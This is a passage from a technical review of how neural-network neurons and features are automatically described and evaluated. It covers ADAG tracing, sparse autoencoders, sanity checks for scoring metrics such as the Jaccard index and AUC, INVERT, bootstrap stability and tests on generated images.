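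NeuronScope in effect joins several descriptions with OR, which should improve recall. It uses only high activations, so it still misses anything that activates the neuron more weakly. It also doesn't use the output, so a neuron with five accurate modes could fail the swap test, as GPT-4's neurons did.

### Tracing neurons through the network

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ADAG*, keep neurons as the basic unit but describe what groups of them do in a particular task. They use Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" The method has four steps:

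1. Estimate each neuron's contribution to the five most likely next tokens by multiplying its activation by the gradient, which measures how much those tokens' scores would change if the activation changed slightly. Keep only neurons above a threshold.
2. For each remaining neuron, estimate how much each input token contributes to its activation and how much the neuron contributes to each possible next token.
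3. Group neurons that are similar in both respects. Two neurons that respond to the same words but have opposite effects on the answer should end up in different groups.
4. Have language models describe the inputs and outputs of each group, and score the descriptions by simulation.

A neuron's activation often depends on much earlier words, so it is important to look at more than the highlighted token. Arora and colleagues found that the eight preceding tokens explain the activations well only in the first three layers. In the first layer, the neuron that contributes most to the next token is at an earlier position in the text more than half the time.

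For the Dallas question, the model normally answers "Austin" with a probability of 96.5 percent. Arora and colleagues set one group of neurons at a time to zero:

| Group's description | Result |
|---|---|
| Capital city first token | "Texas" becomes the top answer, with 93.4 percent |
| Dallas Texas | "Austin" falls to 52.7 percent and "Oklahoma" rises to 22.1 percent |
| Not southern capitals | "Austin" rises to 98.4 percent |

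These results fit the descriptions well. Without the neurons for capital cities, the model still identifies the state but not its capital, and without those for Dallas and Texas, it becomes uncertain about the state. Removing most other groups had little effect, so the changes don't come simply from removing neurons. This is much stronger causal evidence than Huang and colleagues found for GPT-4's descriptions.

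The descriptions are also narrower. "Dallas Texas" describes what a group does in questions about state capitals, and the same neurons may do something else in a recipe. With 64 groups to choose from, it is easier to find a few striking examples than to show a consistent success rate. ADAG therefore doesn't fix the original descriptions, which were supposed to hold for one neuron in any text.

### Directions instead of neurons

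Much current research describes directions in activation space instead of neurons. A direction assigns a weight to every neuron in a layer, and its activation is the weighted sum of the neurons' activations. A single neuron is the special case in which all the other weights are zero. In the example with three topics, "neuron 1 minus neuron 2" is a direction that is positive only for football, although neither neuron responds only to football. A matching condition on several neurons, like those ExItNeRdoM found in the digit classifiers, gives each neuron its own interval instead of adding up their activations.

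According to Bau Lab's overview *Automated Interpretability*, Bills and colleagues had already searched layer 10 of GPT-2 XL for directions that GPT-4 could describe well. These directions averaged a score of 0.718, compared with 0.147 for the layer's neurons. The comparison is biased towards the directions, because the search selected them for their scores. Huang and colleagues also showed that even descriptions scoring above 0.8 can contain many errors.

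The most common tool today is the sparse autoencoder, an additional network that rewrites a layer's activations as a sum of a few directions from a very large set. Barez and colleagues report that researchers have found millions of features this way, many of which respond to a single attribute more consistently than neurons do. Some also change the model's behaviour when researchers intervene on them. But Barez and colleagues also list attributes that no single direction represents well and features that turned out to have no causal role. Saphra and Wiegreffe note in *Mechanistic?* (2024) that sparse autoencoders need the same resource-intensive causal tests as the older methods for neurons.

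The other two reasons for failure also apply to directions. Gur-Arieh and colleagues took 1,850 features from sparse autoencoders for Gemma-2 that had never activated on the reference dataset. Using inputs based on the output descriptions, they activated 62 percent of those in the hidden state and 9 percent of those in the feed-forward layers, so the features had often failed to activate because the dataset lacked suitable texts. For other features in Gemma-2's hidden state, descriptions based on activating texts passed the output test only 49 percent of the time, compared with 57 percent for VocabProj.

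Choosing what to describe is also harder with directions. A layer has a fixed number of neurons but infinitely many directions, and in the BERT experiments random directions showed patterns about as often as neurons did. Arora and colleagues cite their own earlier finding that a model uses similarly few units for a given task, whether those units are neurons or sparse autoencoder features. Neurons may therefore be a practical choice for tracing how a model reaches a particular answer, provided that researchers describe them in groups and test their effects.

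## Testing the scores and the stability of neuron descriptions

Nearly every method so far tries many descriptions and keeps the one with the highest score, so any bias in the score ends up in the description. Concept induction's coverage score, for example, favoured labels for rare objects. Oikarinen and colleagues therefore tested the scores.

They first showed that 19 published evaluation methods all compare a neuron's activations on the probing dataset with labels that record whether each input has the attribute. The methods differ in the score, the source of the labels, the type of input (a whole image, a pixel or a token) and the dataset. For example, when people judge whether a label fits the images that activate a neuron most, they are measuring recall. Bills and colleagues' simulation test measures the correlation between a neuron's activations and labels from GPT-4. This framework,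 called NeuronEval, lets researchers change the score and keep everything else the same.

### Two sanity checks

Both tests start with a neuron and its correct label. The missing labels test removes the label at random from about half of the inputs that have it, which makes the description too narrow. The extra labels test adds the label to random inputs until about twice as many have it, which makes the description too broad. A sound score should fall in both cases.

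Suppose a neuron is active for the four photographs out of twelve that show a bird:

| Photographs | Neuron | Correct labels | Labels removed | Labels added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | active | bird | bird | bird |
| 3 and 4 | active | bird | none | bird |
| 5 to 8 | inactive | none | none | bird |
| 9 to 12 | inactive | none | none | none |

With the correct labels, every score in the next table is 1. The last two columns add 988 photographs that show no bird and leave the neuron inactive.

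| Score | 12 photographs, labels removed | 12 photographs, labels added | 1,000 photographs, labels removed | 1,000 photographs, labels added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 0.50 | 1 | 0.50 | 1 |
| Precision | 1 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Jaccard index | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Accuracy | 0.83 | 0.67 | 0.998 | 0.996 |
| AUC, label predicts neuron | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.998 |
| AUC, neuron detects label | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.999 | 0.75 |
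| Mean activation difference | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.998 | 0.50 |
| Correlation | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.71 |

Recall depends only on photographs 1 to 4, the ones in the interval. The wrong labels are all on other photographs, so they can't lower recall.

AUC stands for "area under the curve" and has two versions. In the "neuron detects label" version, it is the probability that a random photograph with the label activates the neuron more strongly than a random one without it, counting ties as half. The other version swaps the roles of the label and the neuron. The mean activation difference is the neuron's average activation on photographs with the label minus its average on those without it.

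With 12 photographs, only recall and precision ever fail to change at all in response to an error. With 1,000, accuracy barely changes in either test, and both versions of AUC and the mean activation difference barely change in one test. The many photographs without birds outweigh the few errors. This matters because most attributes are rare. Each ImageNet class, for example, covers only 0.1 percent of the validation images.

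### Which scores pass

Oikarinen and colleagues ran both tests on eight sets of neurons from image and language models. They counted how often the score fell by more than 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1. To pass, a score had to fall by that much for more than 90 percent of the neurons in both tests, and also for simulated neurons that match their label perfectly. The table shows the results for real neurons.

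| Score | Fell when labels were removed | Fell when labels were added | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 99% | 100% | pass |
| Jaccard index | 94% | 100% | pass |
| Recall | 99% | 0% | fail |
| Precision | 46% | 100% | fail |
| Accuracy | 24% | 70% | fail |
| AUC, label predicts neuron | 95% | 59% | fail |
| AUC, neuron detects label | 53% | 100% | fail |
| Mean activation difference | 60% | 99% | fail |
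| Correlation, top-and-random sampling | 88% | 60% | fail |

Three other scores pass: the F1 score, cosine similarity and AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve. However, cosine similarity has a different flaw, because it changes if every activation rises by the same amount. Adding 1 to all the activations in one network lowered cosine similarity's performance on a test with known labels from 0.90 to 0.04, although the next layer could easily cancel the shift.

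Correlation passes on ordinary samples but fails with top-and-random sampling, which Bills and colleagues used for GPT-2 XL. In the version tested here, half of the 50 inputs come from the top 0.2 percent of activations and the rest are random. The random inputs rarely include one that would expose the error, as with the description "year 2000 and 2001", so the score behaves much like recall. Researchers can still sample this way if they weight the inputs to correct for it.

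Errors in real descriptions aren't random, so Oikarinen and colleagues repeated the tests with narrower and broader classes from WordNet, a dictionary that arranges words in a hierarchy. The Jaccard index fell for 92 percent of neurons when the class was narrower and for nearly 100 percent when it was broader.

### Neurons with known labels

Another test used neurons whose correct labels are known, mostly in output layers, where each neuron represents one class. The researchers scored every pairing of a neuron with a candidate label and checked whether the correct pairs ranked above the incorrect ones. A perfect ranking gives 1 and a random one gives about 0. Averaged over ten experiments, ranking by correlation gave 0.88, the Jaccard index 0.81, precision 0.80, AUC with the neuron as the detector of the label 0.76, and recall 0.67.

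Although precision failed a sanity check, it comes close to the Jaccard index here, partly because many of these experiments have few overlapping labels. Recall can also score very high as long as no candidate is too broad. With only ImageNet's 1,000 separate classes as candidates, recall and the Jaccard index both reached 0.999. Adding about 400 broader classes and matching artificial neurons lowered the Jaccard index to 0.88 and recall to 0.08.

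Correlation probably outperforms the Jaccard index because it uses the exact activations instead of a single threshold. But output neurons are trained to match a label, and Oikarinen and colleagues warn that hidden neurons may be different.

### When the Jaccard index fails

The Jaccard index passes on average, but it can still reward a description that is too broad. Adding random labels raises the index whenever the following condition holds:

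inputs in the interval without the label / inputs outside the interval without the label > current index

Suppose an interval covers 340 of 1,000 pixels, and an unrelated formula is true of 200 pixels, including 68 in the interval. The index is 68/472, or 0.14. If the formula becomes true of another 200 random pixels, it overlaps with the interval on about 136 pixels and the index rises to 136/604, or 0.23. The lists of common colours for the lowest activations of scene neurons are probably an example of this effect.

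For neuron 9 in the dementia classifier, the left side of the condition is at most 26/124, or 0.21, which is below the index of 0.83. Adding random labels would therefore lower the index, as it should.

The index can also fail to penalise a description that is too narrow. Removing labels lowered the index for only 57 percent of the output neurons of a ResNet-18 trained on Places365. The intervals probably contained very few images. Recall falls as soon as one image in the interval loses its label, and it fell for 96 percent of these neurons, about what we would expect with four or five images per interval.

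If an interval contains four images, all with an attribute that 100 images share, the index is 4/100. If we remove the attribute's label from half of the 100 images but three of the four in the interval keep it, the index rises to 3/51, or about 0.06. When an interval contains far fewer images than the correct attribute covers, a narrower attribute can easily score higher. The top 0.5 percent of activations is such an interval for a neuron that responds to walls, so a search might replace "wall" with something that is common only on the walls that activate the neuron most.

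### INVERT: formulas chosen by AUC

*Labeling Neural Representations with Inverse Recognition* (Bykov, Kopf and colleagues, 2023) introduces INVERT, a method that doesn't require choosing an interval. INVERT looks for the formula with the highest AUC in the version "neuron detects label". It needs only one activation and a set of labels for each image, so nobody has to outline objects.

INVERT uses a beam search much like Mu and Andreas's. With ImageNet's 1,000 classes, 473 broader classes and a beam width of three, each step creates about 17,700 formulas.

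Because this score barely changes when correct labels are missing, the search tends to choose descriptions that are too narrow. Bykov and colleagues noticed this and required each formula to cover a minimum share of images. For neuron 88 of a ResNet-18, the loosest of three settings gives "recreational vehicle OR trailer truck OR garbage truck", which covers 0.3 percent of images and has an AUC of 0.96. With a minimum of 1 percent, the result is "(public transport OR motor vehicle) AND NOT car", with an AUC of 0.82. The minimum helps, but the AUC can't show which description is right, because it tends to be higher for the narrower one.

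The table shows how far the two scores can diverge on a scene classifier like Mu and Andreas's. It gives averages over the neurons in the last convolutional layer.

| Attributes in the formula | INVERT: AUC | INVERT: Jaccard index | Search by Jaccard index: AUC | Search by Jaccard index: Jaccard index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.896 | 0.006 | 0.837 | 0.058 |
| 2 | 0.997 | 0.002 | 0.831 | 0.076 |
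| 3 | 0.998 | 0.003 | 0.818 | 0.085 |

When INVERT's formulas include a second attribute, their AUC becomes nearly perfect but their Jaccard index falls. Many of these formulas are probably true of only a few images. A formula that is true only of the single most active image has an AUC of exactly 1, and with enough rare attributes, the search can often find a formula close to that.

Bykov and colleagues take the comparison as evidence against the Jaccard index instead. For one neuron, the attributes with the highest AUC, such as "throne room" and "fur", match the four images that activate it most better than "nursery" and "attic", which have the highest Jaccard indices. But judging attributes by the most activating images has the same weakness as recall, and four images is a very small sample.

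INVERT also did better in a test on output neurons, finding the correct class for 73 to 87 percent of them in three ImageNet networks, compared with 19 or 20 percent for Network Dissection. The difference probably comes from Network Dissection's pixel-level comparison rather than its score, the Jaccard index. Network Dissection had to compare output neurons, which have no activation maps, with outlines made from rectangular boxes. In the known-label test above, the Jaccard index on whole images ranked ImageNet's classes almost perfectly.

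INVERT adds the Mann-Whitney significance test, which Dalal and colleagues later used for concept induction. The test can reject a label that has no relation to the neuron. In one example, a poor label had a p-value of 0.35, while INVERT's labels all had p-values below 0.005.

Like the redescription p-value, this one doesn't account for the number of candidates. The test doesn't prevent narrow formulas either. In a dataset of 1,000 images, a formula that is true only of the image with the highest activation has an exact two-sided p-value of 0.002.

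The bound from Yan and colleagues accounts for the number of candidates. For AUC, it depends mainly on how many images have the attribute. With 1,473 candidates and an ImageNet class of 50 images, the observed AUC is within 0.33 of the true AUC with 95 percent confidence. An observed AUC of 0.96 would then guarantee a true AUC of only 0.63 at that confidence level. The bound is conservative, but it is a good reason to distrust a high AUC when few images have the attribute.

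### Repeating the labelling on resampled data

A sound score can still pick a different description if the images change. To measure this, Yan and colleagues use the bootstrap, a standard statistical method that imitates collecting new data by resampling the data one already has:

1. Draw as many images from the probing dataset as it contains, putting each one back after drawing it. Some images appear several times and others not at all.
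2. Label the neuron using only this sample.
3. Repeat both steps 100 times and count how often each label wins.
4. Starting with the most frequent label, add labels to a set until together they account for at least 95 of the 100 runs.

The researchers applied this to the last layers of three image networks, using Broden's images and attributes. For each method and network, they report how often, on average, a neuron received its most frequent label, and how many labels it took to cover 90 percent of the runs.

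| Network | Network Dissection: most frequent label | Network Dissection: labels needed | CLIP-Dissect: most frequent label | CLIP-Dissect: labels needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 79% | 2.1 | 67% | 3.1 |
| ViT-B/16 | 91% | 1.3 | 51% | 5.9 |
| ConvNeXt-Base | 28% | 7.0 | 54% | 5.6 |

On ResNet-50, about one run in five gives a neuron a different Network Dissection label from its usual one. On ConvNeXt-Base, nearly three in four do, so publishing a single label for each neuron would be misleading. Some of these changes may be harmless, because two different labels can name similar things. In another experiment, with probing datasets of 100 to 50,000 images, one neuron's labels included "merchandising", "slogan" and "signage", which are related, but another's included "python", "reptiles" and "sculpture".

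Labels can be stable without being good, because resampling won't reveal a mistake that a method always makes. Network Dissection's labels were most stable on ViT-B/16, but its labels for a network of this type did very poorly in the simulation test.

### What the stated probability means

Yan and colleagues prove a lower bound on the probability that the set contains the correct label. It requires two assumptions:

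- The correct attribute is one of the candidates.
- Its true score, over all inputs of that kind, is higher than that of every other candidate by some fixed margin.

If the set accounts for 95 of 100 runs, the correct label can be missing only if at most five runs chose it. If each run had an independent 80 percent chance of finding the correct label, so low a count would be practically impossible.

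The bound therefore depends on how reliable a single run is, and a reliable run needs a lot of data if the candidates are close. For the Jaccard index and the 1,198 attributes in Broden, guaranteeing 80 percent reliability takes about 7,500 inputs in at least one of the two supports if the margin is 0.05, and about 190,000 if it is 0.01. Small margins seem common. For neuron 56 of the scene classifier, the best formula and the one from beam search differ by only 0.006. In practice, the margin is unknown.

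The proof assumes the 100 runs are independent, but they aren't, because all the samples come from the same dataset. If that dataset happens to contain misleading images, most of the samples will contain them too. So a set of labels that accounts for 95 percent of the runs doesn't have a 95 percent chance of including the correct one. The set is more useful as a warning, because a set of seven labels clearly shows that the data aren't enough to choose one.

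The extra computation is modest for single labels. For CLIP-Dissect on ConvNeXt-Base, 100 runs took only about 30 percent longer than one, because the network processes the images only once. Formulas need a new search for each run. With La Rosa and Gilpin's exact search on Broden, 100 runs would take about 160 hours per neuron. A few dozen runs of a fast beam search would be more realistic and would also show which clauses of a formula change from run to run.

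### Testing descriptions on generated images

*CoSy* (Kopf, Bommer and colleagues, 2024) tests descriptions on new images instead of resampling old ones. An image generator makes 50 images from each description. *CoSy* then compares the neuron's activations on these with its activations on ordinary control images, using AUC and a version of the mean activation difference.

For output neurons with known classes, the correct description had an average AUC of 0.98 or 0.99 and a random one 0.44 to 0.49, so the test can detect a completely wrong label. For 50 hidden neurons in each of six networks, the average AUC was 0.73 to 0.96 for INVERT's descriptions, 0.78 to 0.95 for CLIP-Dissect's and 0.44 to 0.65 for MILAN's. INVERT has an advantage because it chooses its labels by AUC. MILAN may be at a disadvantage because descriptions such as "white areas" or "nothing" are hard for an image generator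 to depict. In a ResNet-18, descriptions of neurons in earlier layers tended to score worse.

However, like the test with generated images in *Select, Hypothesize and Verify*, this test can't detect a description that is too narrow. Oikarinen and colleagues explain that this is hard to avoid with generated images. Only those images have the label, but some control images may show the same thing, so some correct labels are missing. Scores that tolerate missing labels are a sensible choice for such data, but those scores fail the missing labels test.

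They suggest combining generated images with a measurement of recall on real ones, as Huang and colleagues did with texts for GPT-2 XL.

### What the probing dataset leaves out

All of these scores compare activations with labels, so they can't identify an attribute that nobody labelled. For example, when Bykov and colleagues used ImageNet's own labels, INVERT described neuron 154 of a ResNet-18 as "African chameleon". After they added 50 images with Chinese watermarks and 50 with Latin ones, the description changed to "Chinese text", with an AUC of 0.99.

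Resampling the original images could not have produced this description, even if the results were stable, because the correct attribute was not among the candidates. A score also can't distinguish between two attributes that always occur together in the dataset, such as a watermark and the kind of product photograph that usually carries it. Distinguishing them requires images that have one attribute without the other, like those the researchers made by adding watermarks to random ImageNet pictures.

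Scores also don't measure how a neuron affects the output, and testing that requires interventions. Neuron 154 has one of the three largest weights for the class "carton", so the network may treat Chinese watermarks as evidence of a cardboard box. To test this, one could add a watermark to pictures of other objects and check whether "carton" is less likely when the neuron is held at its activation from before the watermark was added than when it is free to respond.
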